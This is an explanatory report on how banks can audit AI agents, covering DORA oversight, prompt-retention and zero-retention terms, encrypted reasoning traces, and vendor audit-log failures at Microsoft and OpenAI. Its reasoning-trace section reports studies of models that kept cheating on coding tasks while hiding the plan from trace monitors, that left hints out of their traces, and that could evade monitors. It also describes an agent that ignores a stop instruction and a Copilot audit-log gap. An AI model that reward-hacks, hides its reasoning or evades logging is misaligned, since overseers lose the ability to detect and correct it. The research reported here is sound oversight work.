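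The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including the European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Some of the designated groups train AI models, but none of the 19 companies is primarily an AI developer. An AI developer could be added later, since the authorities must update the list every year and suppliers may apply to be designated. A developer that banks reach only through a cloud host may be harder to identify, because the registers may list only the host.

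One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. Its staff can demand contracts, audit reports and incident reports. They can examine and copy records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", and summon the supplier's representatives to explain them. They can also enter business premises in the EU and seal records during an inspection. These powers would cover request logs on the host's machines if the logs were relevant to the overseer's work.

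A supplier that obstructs an information request or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that rejects the overseer's recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the overseer may publicly name a supplier whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

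Outside the EU, the overseer can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the local authority raises no objection. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes an arrangement with Britain that keeps both conditions and typically gives the UK authorities three to six weeks' notice. These conditions matter for suppliers whose engineers and records are mostly in the United States. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

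The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (July 2026) suggests steps that financial firms can take under existing law. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026), the statement concentrates on cyber risk, and oversight of critical suppliers will increasingly address risks from these models. The statement places no new legal duties on AI developers, but lawyers who act for technology suppliers argue in Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* that it will lead banks to question developers more closely and insist on DORA's contract terms, including audit rights.

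### How much the right is worth to a small bank

Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, and about 29% of them originated with third-party suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. So banks often have reason to look inside a supplier's systems. These figures don't show how many banks asked for an audit, and public figures on refusals, renegotiated contracts and pooled audits are hard to find. The lawyers writing on frontier AI say they have spent years advising suppliers on banks' DORA demands, which suggests that the terms are being negotiated. But they give no numbers and see only the suppliers' side.

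A sceptic would say that a small bank's right to audit a company like Amazon has little practical value, because the bank can't afford the experts and the supplier wouldn't worry about losing its business. Suppliers also offer an easier option. Vennekotter, who heads regulatory assurance for Amazon Web Services in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, points customers to compliance guides and downloadable certificates. A small bank will probably download a certificate and not conduct its own audit.

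Defenders of DORA can reply that small banks don't need to act alone. They can share the cost of a pooled audit, and the lead overseer can examine a designated host with powers no customer has. The contract also gives the bank's supervisor a right to inspect the supplier, even if it is a software firm too small to be designated. This is a good answer for the security of a big cloud host, because one competent inspection is worth more than hundreds of questionnaires from banks that can't check the replies.

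This oversight helps less with the refused loan, because the lead overseer assesses how the supplier manages technology risk across the financial sector and has little reason to retrieve one applicant's prompt. Libnanews' *Banks* account of the European Central Bank's supervisory priorities for 2027–29 describes a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers and more inspections of how banks manage suppliers. The review focuses mainly on whether a bank can keep operating if a supplier fails. If the developer is neither a subcontractor nor a designated supplier, neither kind of audit clearly covers it.

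### Access without a required record

DORA gives a bank access to a supplier's systems and documents, but it doesn't require anyone to keep prompts, reasoning traces, tool calls or any other record of how a model behaved. Its technical standards do require banks to log events such as log-ins, system changes and network traffic. A bank could learn from those logs that someone broke into the loan system, but not that the model counted a salary payment twice.

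The duty to help with incidents has a similar limit. It covers incidents connected with the technology service, and DORA defines these in terms of compromised security. Bad reasoning by an agent that otherwise runs normally doesn't clearly qualify, so the bank may have to pay for the software firm's help in investigating the refusal.

From December 2027, the AI Act will supply part of what is missing, through its retention duties and its requirement of a written agreement with suppliers. Until then, the bank can use Article 30 of DORA, which already calls for precise performance targets. The bank can make one of those targets the delivery of a complete tool-call log within five working days, for any decision in the past two years. The software firm can agree to that for records in its own product, but for anything that exists only on the host's machines, it can promise only what the host's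 terms allow.

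## Prompts, retention and reasoning traces when a model is sold through an API or a cloud

How the software firm buys the model affects what it can promise the bank. It can send requests to the developer's own API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another), or buy the same model through a cloud host, which could be Microsoft's Azure (where the service is called Foundry), Amazon Web Services (AWS, where it is called Bedrock) or Google Cloud. The choice may change which company keeps the prompt, how long it keeps it and the rules on who can read it, even though the loan recommendation may be much the same.

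Developers and hosts keep prompts mainly to monitor for abuse by customers. Automated classifiers screen prompts and outputs for forbidden uses, such as planning a cyberattack, and staff may read what the classifiers flag. A customer who wants to reconstruct a decision may have no way to retrieve these logs.

### Who holds the prompt on each route

When a software firm buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

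If the firm buys an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft keeps the copy. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, gave the same 30-day limit and said OpenAI could not access the data. Microsoft had already made that promise in 2024, in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft stores the abuse-monitoring data in the geography the customer chose, even when it processes the prompt elsewhere.

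For OpenAI's proprietary models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that its classifiers flag, keeps it for up to 30 days, and doesn't share it with OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor (the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf) for its Claude models, both on its own API and in Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the model there. Anthropic therefore handles customers' data even when they buy Claude from Microsoft, whereas OpenAI doesn't handle the data of customers who buy GPT from Microsoft.

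InfoQ (2026) reports that even with Foundry's "Hosted on Azure" option, automatic safeguards can still flag content for review by Anthropic's staff. It also quotes an anonymous practitioner on Reddit who said that his client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. This is a single remark, but it is consistent with what one would expect from banks' outsourcing rules.

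Product names don't always show which company processes the customer's data. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and the company that manages each version is its data processor. AWS customers can buy Claude through Bedrock, where AWS is the processor, or through "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic is. If the only description in a bank's contract is that the agent uses "Claude on AWS", the bank can't tell from that wording which company has its applicants' prompts.

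Anthropic's retention rules also depend on the model. *Covered Models* lists the models that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, and their prompts and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days. For other models, Anthropic's documentation says that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, but it also calls the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". These statements are hard to reconcile, so a careful buyer would ask for the retention period in writing.

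| Route | Who screens for abuse | Who stores prompts, and for how long | Can the developer see them? | Customer's own log on by default? | Who may grant an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | OpenAI, up to 30 days | Yes | Partly: one main endpoint stores responses for at least 30 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic, at least 30 days for Covered Models; up to two years for flagged content | Yes | No, for ordinary requests | Anthropic |
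| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, up to 30 days | No | No | Microsoft |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own terms | Yes, at least for flagged content | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | No | No | AWS |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, all Covered Model traffic, up to 30 days; nothing for earlier models such as Opus 4.8 | No | No | AWS, in coordination with Anthropic |
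| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google handles the data | Google, 30 days for Covered Models | No | No | Google or Anthropic |

The table describes ordinary commercial terms in late 2026, though the Azure row for OpenAI models is based partly on older documents. Government customers can negotiate their own terms.

The column on customers' own logs matters most for the loan. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock can copy every request and response into the customer's own storage, but only if the customer turns this feature on. Customers must also set up such logging themselves on Azure and Google Cloud. Anthropic's export of traces in OpenTelemetry, an open format for monitoring data, is still in beta.

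The default 30-day copies would be gone by the time the applicant complains, so the software firm needs to keep its own log from the first day. Even that log can be incomplete if the vendor's logging service loses entries.

### Zero data retention, step by step

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer or host doesn't store prompts and outputs after serving the request. Suppose the software firm uses it for the loan agent.

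1. The software firm applies and waits for approval. OpenAI approves each customer and may set further requirements. Anthropic enables the term for one organisation at a time, so a new subsidiary's account isn't covered automatically. The bank can't apply, because the account belongs to the software firm.
2. The prompt arrives and the model reads the applicant's salary payments and credit history as usual. Zero retention doesn't hide data from the machines that process it. Real-time classifiers still check the request and can block it.
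3. The model returns its recommendation, and the company doesn't save the prompt or the answer.
4. Some by-products remain. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results. OpenAI may hold encrypted data derived from the prompt on the processing machine for up to 24 hours, so that a repeated prompt runs faster.
5. Exceptions can still produce a stored copy. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even under zero retention.

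Several features aren't covered by the zero-retention arrangement because they need storage to work. On Anthropic's API, these include batch jobs, uploaded files and code execution. Anthropic doesn't block these features for zero-retention customers, so it will store payslips that an engineer uploads as files. Claude Managed Agents, which runs whole agents on Anthropic's servers, keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. A loan agent built on it would leave a fuller record than one that sends individual requests. OpenAI also excludes its endpoint for hosted agents from zero retention.

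Not retaining prompts and outputs reduces safety because a classifier can't detect some problems from a single request. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question might come from a security engineer, and only the two together suggest an attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives a second example, an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when a customer has modified abuse monitoring and nobody reviews the content.

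Zero retention also removes a second copy of the evidence. If the software firm's own log turns out to be damaged a week after a bad run of refusals, the host has no prompts to compare it with. The developer also can't check real cases to see whether its model misreads a certain kind of payslip. But if the complaint comes after four months, zero retention makes little difference, because the prompts would have been deleted by then under ordinary retention too.

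Customers want the term because many of them must keep other people's information confidential. Law firms have to protect communications with clients, and a supplier that holds no copy can't leak it or be forced to hand it over. A bank also has one fewer set of customer data to track in its supply chain. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warns professionals in these fields about putting sensitive documents into a model that requires retention. Lutkus wrote it for a security vendor, which benefits from such worries, though they are common ones.

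Hospitals need zero retention less than sales pitches usually imply. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, lets a supplier store patient data under a suitable agreement and safeguards. Anthropic tells such customers to use its HIPAA arrangement, which combines encryption, access controls and audit logging, and says they don't also need zero retention. The remaining reason for hospitals to want zero retention is to keep as few copies of patient data as possible.

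Rules on where data is stored can also reduce the records kept for European customers. An OpenAI customer that wants its data stored outside the United States must first get approval for one of the company's modified retention arrangements, which include zero retention. If a bank asks its software firm to keep prompts in the EU, OpenAI may therefore keep less of an abuse-monitoring record.

### Minimum retention for the strongest models

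Until June 2026, a customer could usually get a host to keep nothing. An early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that Bedrock did not store prompts or outputs and that no human reviewed them, although AWS might share classifier metrics with model developers.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention on every platform. On Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic and allowed human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the data had stayed with AWS for every earlier model.

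Anthropic argued that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Channel Insider quotes a risk report in which the company expected the retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Microsoft, one of those customers, sold Fable 5 to its own customers but told its employees not to use it, according to The Free Press Journal.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine the content and send OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the prompts with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic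 requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule.

Anthropic soon changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that combines automated monitoring with the option to keep retained data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention for their internal business applications. On Bedrock, this exemption runs to 31 December 2026. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, because Anthropic still lists 30-day retention as the default for all six Covered Models, including Fable 5.2, released in November.

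AWS also stopped passing the data on, and its *Data retention* now describes "provider_data_share" as a legacy setting that shares nothing. Customers instead permit AWS to keep Fable prompts for "up to" 30 days and review them itself. Anthropic says "at least" 30 days, so it is unclear whether AWS can delete the prompts sooner.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but on Bedrock the reviewers work for AWS. AWS can see the suspicious prompts there, while Anthropic can see those sent through its own API. If someone spread an attack across both routes, each company would see only part of the pattern unless they shared signals.

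AWS and Anthropic both enforce the retention rule in software. If an AWS customer has set its account to zero retention and calls Fable 5.2, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. Anthropic's API does the same for organisations that don't permit retention. Few of the arrangements for the loan agent fail closed in this way.

OpenAI hasn't imposed a minimum retention period on a whole class of models, but it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. This exception has two versions. In one, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. In the other, which it reserves for preventing or investigating severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

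Private Safety Processing leaves the full record with the customer. This suits an honest bank, but if the customer is misusing the model, OpenAI has an alert and must ask that customer for the evidence. It can still suspend the account. The better argument for the design is that a customer with a strict duty of secrecy might otherwise choose a service with no monitoring across requests. The published description comes from OpenAI, so the system's accuracy in detecting misuse remains to be shown.

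The speed of these changes is itself a problem for a bank. If it recorded in May 2026 that Bedrock stored no prompts, that record would have been wrong for Fable 5 in June, when the prompts went to Anthropic, and would have needed correcting again once AWS kept them. The software firm may also have to choose between the strongest model and a promise it has already made to the bank. Anthropic lets the makers of some products built on Claude extend zero retention to their business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic.

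### The New York Times v. OpenAI

Retention terms normally make an exception for legal duties, and a copyright case showed how broad it can be. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. The Times and other publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete the evidence.

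The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers on ordinary terms. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, and to preserve further logs from accounts the publishers identified.

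The parties then disputed who could read the logs. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but later wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. According to OpenAI, the conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they predate any court order to stop deleting logs.

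In April 2025, a software firm on OpenAI's ordinary API terms could have told the bank that its prompts would be deleted after 30 days. By June this was no longer true, although neither the firm nor OpenAI had broken its contract. With zero retention, the firm could have kept its promise, because there would have been no log to preserve. This is a large part of why zero retention appeals to lawyers.

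It also limits what a court can do for the loan applicant. If the software firm has zero retention, even a timely preservation order against the host would preserve nothing, and her lawyer would have to seek the prompt from the firm.

### Reasoning traces that the deployer can't read

Even a complete log of prompts and outputs may omit the model's reasoning. OpenAI's API doesn't return its models' raw reasoning traces, but a customer can request a summary and an encrypted copy of the trace. Since the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic has also generally returned summaries, with the full reasoning encrypted.

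When the loan agent asks for a credit report, the model stops until the result arrives, and then needs its earlier reasoning to continue. The software firm therefore sends the encrypted copy of the trace back with the report, and the developer's system decrypts it. The developer doesn't need to store the trace between requests, so the method also works under zero retention. But the firm can't decrypt the trace, so it could keep all of it for the AI Act's six months without being able to read it.

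Suppose that, according to the summary, the applicant's income was too low for her existing commitments. The full trace might show that the model omitted her second job, or that it inferred her nationality from her surname and treated this as a risk. The software firm can find some errors by comparing the recommendation with the salary data or running the same application again under a different surname. But it can't check whether the summary left out the step that mattered. Turning on invocation logging wouldn't help, because a log of the response can contain only what the model service returned.

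Developers withhold reasoning traces partly to stop rivals from copying their models. A competitor can train a cheaper model on the step-by-step working of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said they used some of the prompts to get Claude to set out its reasoning. These are one company's allegations against its competitors, but the commercial motive is plausible.

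A second reason to hide the reasoning trace is that a model may work through a dangerous procedure there before refusing to describe it in the answer. A developer could give the trace the same safety training as the answer, but this might also teach the model to conceal its reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said it hid the raw trace partly because it wanted to monitor what the model wrote freely and didn't want to show users text that had received no safety training.

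This is the more serious argument, because publishing traces would create pressure to clean them up. It is weaker for a software firm that needs to investigate a refused loan than for the general public, because the firm could read the trace under a confidentiality agreement and never show it to the applicant. Anthropic has invited customers who need the full output to contact its sales team, which suggests that selective access is technically possible. If the software firm ran an open model itself, it would have the trace anyway.

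Seeing the reasoning trace wouldn't establish why the model refused the loan. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A trace is useful evidence of any error it contains, but finding no errors in it is much weaker evidence that the model reasoned properly.

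Traces are useful only as long as models keep writing informative ones. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks, using a second model to read its traces and lowering its score when they revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

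OpenAI's stated practice follows from this result. The company aims to hide traces from the automated graders that score a model's work during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, urges developers to measure how well traces reveal misbehaviour and to take the results into account when they train and release models. Both OpenAI's practice and the paper's recommendations are voluntary, and a customer can't enforce them.

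In September 2026, OpenAI reported a setback with GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model. It found that models of this class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

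OpenAI nevertheless said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating. A monitor that works on one model may miss more on the next, even if the developer never trains on the traces directly. The software firm could not detect such a decline in its loan agent because it receives only summaries, which could remain just as fluent while the traces behind them revealed less.

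## Vendor audit logs that were withheld or lost: Microsoft and OpenAI

Vendors of cloud and AI services also keep audit logs, which record actions in a customer's account, such as who opened a mailbox, read a file or created an access key. If someone steals a loan officer's password, the bank will check these logs first. The customer usually can't produce them itself, because the events happen on the vendor's machines. It relies on the vendor to record the events, keep the records and admit when some are missing.

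### The 2023 intrusion into government email

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. It got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and about 500 personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

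The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of mail access called MailItemsAccessed. The alert went off on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

State had this log because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a premium audit service. The Commerce Department had no such licence because of the price, so it didn't have the log. When Microsoft told Commerce on 23 June that the department was also a victim, Microsoft switched on the extra logging, but this captured only new events. Microsoft couldn't hand over the earlier records because it had never collected them.

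Microsoft had some data from its internal tools for tracking attackers, and it gave Commerce parts of the audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. Microsoft's first reports dated the theft from Commerce to 21 June, but later logs showed that the group had got in on 6 June. British victims also lacked the premium log. Like Commerce, they had to rely on the account of Microsoft, whose security had failed, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

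The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It thought Microsoft itself could probably have stopped or detected the attack by checking for tokens that didn't match the way it generated them. Microsoft also lacked the logs to establish how the group got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation and soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of it, but it didn't issue a correction until March 2024.

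Microsoft notified the victims, although some took the messages for spam. Laws and contracts limited what it could tell the US government about the victims without their consent. The Board urged cloud companies to report suspected state-backed intrusions even where no regulation required it, which suggests that the Board saw gaps in the legal duty to report. Microsoft had little to notify anyone about regarding the missing log, because the cheaper licences did not normally include it.

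### Wider free logging

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had been asking Microsoft for broader logging for more than a year before the intrusion became public. Microsoft agreed in July 2023, promising in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers of its standard audit service would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also raised the default retention period from 90 days to 180. The rollout began that September, and in February 2024 CISA announced that Microsoft would automatically turn on the logs for all federal civilian agencies that used its audit service, whatever their licence.

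The longer period would cover the loan applicant's complaint, but it is still short for tracing a patient intruder. Redmond Magazine's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023) noted that CISA's advisory had recommended the premium service, which kept logs for a year. Even a year could be too short. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that Microsoft was telling customers to examine logs back to April 2021, while those on the premium E5 licence could look back only to September 2022. Customers on the cheaper E3 licence could see nothing from before June 2023.

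The Board recommended that cloud companies agree, as a minimum standard, to provide free logs of all access to a customer's business data, including their own access, and to keep those logs for at least six months. It also wanted them to keep logs of their own signing keys for at least two years after a key expires. The Board had no power to enforce these recommendations.

### Copilot's incomplete audit records

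Free logs are of limited use if they omit events. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files, and the audit log should name each file Copilot uses. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes didn't. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he describes how a user could get a summary of a file without leaving the usual record by wording the request in a certain way. He found the gap by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, and he concluded that ordinary users could trigger it by accident.

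Korman called the resulting log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower fault, in which Microsoft recorded an event without naming the file. A bank would therefore have seen that an employee had used Copilot, but not that she had asked it about a particular applicant. The flaw gave her no new access, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user is allowed to open. But it made a dishonest employee less likely to be caught gathering customer files before leaving for a competitor.

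The missing detail was never written to the audit log, so a customer could have discovered the gap only by comparing the log with activity the customer already knew about. Microsoft was better placed to detect the gap and had been warned. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, disclosed the same problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*.

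Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and completed the fix on 17 August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros then tested the fix and found that the audit records listed the files. Microsoft issued no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It first told Korman that it issued CVEs only when customers had to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When he objected that this wasn't its policy, Microsoft said it had issued none because the flaw was rated "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers, and he published his account five days later.

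Microsoft's first reason doesn't work for an audit log, because the fix corrects only future records, though it makes sense for a flaw that an update closes completely. Suppose the bank had investigated a leak in July and cleared an employee because the log showed no access to the file. The bank would need to know about the gap to reopen the case. Microsoft had a good reason to stay quiet until the fix on 17 August, but not after it, because an earlier public notice would have taught dishonest employees the method.

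The reasons Microsoft gave Korman were about its own policy on CVEs, not any contract or law. The Board had recommended in 2024 that cloud companies publish all vulnerabilities as CVEs, even those that require no action from customers. Korman also asked about companies that rely on Microsoft's log to comply with HIPAA. These companies have to control and record access to patient data, but they can't know that their records are deficient unless Microsoft tells them. The GDPR requires a company that processes data for a customer to notify that customer of a personal data breach, but a missing file name isn't in itself evidence of a breach.

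A similar gap soon appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool failed to log certain administrative actions, including some that concerned an agent's sharing, authentication and logging. Microsoft fixed this by early October, but by March 2026 the tool was again failing to consistently log two of the four kinds of event that Datadog had reported. A customer that tested its logs only once, after the October fix, would have missed the later failure.

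### OpenAI's missing administrative records

OpenAI lost audit events for its API customers through an engineering mistake. OpenAI (2026) explains on its status page that in November 2025 it split one large service into several smaller ones and misconfigured a setting that one of them needed to publish audit events, so that service dropped the events. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events.

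Customers noticed the problem first, as the State Department and Korman had. After they reported it, OpenAI opened an incident on the afternoon of 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix a little over two hours later. OpenAI doesn't say which day in November the losses began, so the gap can only be estimated at 12 to 16 weeks.

The fault affected 18 types of administrative event. Records of these events would show, for example, that someone at the software firm had created a new key for sending requests to the model, but not what any request contained.

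| Subject | Events dropped | Updates OpenAI could rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | Created, updated, deleted | Only the latest for each key |
| Service accounts (accounts for programs) | Created, updated, deleted | Only the latest for each account |
| Projects | Created, updated, deleted | Only the latest for each project |
| Users | Added, updated, deleted | Only the latest for each user |
| Organisation settings | Updated | Only the latest |
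| Rate limits (caps on usage) | Updated, deleted | Only the latest for each limit |
| Invitations | Sent, accepted, deleted | No update events affected |

OpenAI asked Azure for detailed histories of database changes, but they were unavailable, and OpenAI's own systems hadn't stored all of them. On 22 February, OpenAI began rebuilding log entries from the data it still had. It could not restore the "actor" field, which records the user or key behind a change and details such as the IP address.

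The rebuilt log lacks the details an investigator would most want. If an intruder had taken over an administrator's account at the software firm in December and created a key, the log could show the key but not who made it or from where. If the intruder had raised a rate limit to send a flood of requests and then lowered it again, the log would show only the second change.

OpenAI told customers that some logs might be incomplete and suggested that they consult their own identity and change-management records. It promised to notify affected customers once the recovery was complete, so until then a customer that hadn't read the status page might not have known that its log was incomplete. The write-up omits the number of customers affected, but it is still much more informative than Microsoft's silence over Copilot because it lists the event types and clearly identifies which data is permanently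 lost.

OpenAI cites no contractual or legal duty to notify. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to provide for notice of material developments, and a bank might be able to use that provision to create such a duty. If the contract also makes complete logs a service target, a supplier that stops recording events would find it hard to argue that the service was unaffected. The software firm would need the same term in its own contract with OpenAI.

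The software firm could have detected the missing events by creating a dummy key every week and checking that the audit log showed it. Exporting the log to its own storage wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI never published the events. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event, and says it is adding actor details to its databases as a second source for recovery.

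### Whether customers should pay for security logs

CISA says vendors should provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration". The Cyber Safety Review Board agreed and said that selling detailed security logs as a paid extra "should stop". The 2023 intrusion supports their position. The attackers got in using Microsoft's own key and a flaw in its software, yet customers needed a premium product to see the intrusion. The State Department's purchase of that product also helped others, because the department's report led Microsoft to the 21 other organisations. Customers have little reason to consider this benefit to others when deciding whether to buy logs, so too few will buy them.

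A vendor can reasonably ask, though, why all customers should pay for a log through higher prices if most never open it. The Board called MailItemsAccessed "voluminous" and heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. State's alerts drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, which a small firm can't match. CISA saw that free logs weren't enough, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how to use them.

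Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the Board's review gives a price for storage, but a rough calculation suggests that storage is the smaller part of the cost for AI audit records. If a bank's 10,000 employees each make 20 requests a day to an AI assistant, and each request creates a five-kilobyte record, the total is one gigabyte a day, and 180 days of records would fit on an ordinary laptop. Mail logs may be much larger, and making any log quickly searchable costs more than storing it. The main expense is probably the people and software needed to analyse the logs.

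This favours making log collection and a basic retention period free, and charging for analysis and longer storage, which is roughly what Microsoft eventually did. A log that nobody reads at the time can still be valuable later. Commerce needed the old records to find out what the attackers had taken, and could have brought in CISA's experts to read them.

More logging can also create legal costs. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show which files Copilot consulted, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand those files. This is a reason to set a sensible deletion date, but it barely affects who should pay.

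Microsoft again charges for some logs, this time for AI. It includes records of its own Copilots in the standard audit service, but bills customers per record for AI applications from other companies and keeps those records for 180 days. The customer must turn this feature on first. If a bank hasn't, its Microsoft audit log will have no record of a loan officer pasting an applicant's file into another company's chatbot. Microsoft has a better case for charging here than it had in 2023, because it is monitoring a product it didn't make. But a bank that declines to pay will lack the logs it needs if something goes wrong, as Commerce did, and billing per record costs the most in the departments that use AI most heavily.

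## Government contracts and the developer's view of how its model is used

In the Microsoft and OpenAI cases, customers lacked logs that the vendor controlled. Military customers often want to keep the records themselves and show the developer as little as possible. They have good reason, because their prompts can reveal targets, sources and plans. But the developer may have prohibited certain uses as a condition of sale, and without records it can't tell whether the customer is complying.

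Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, over two such conditions.

### Two restrictions that Anthropic couldn't check

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

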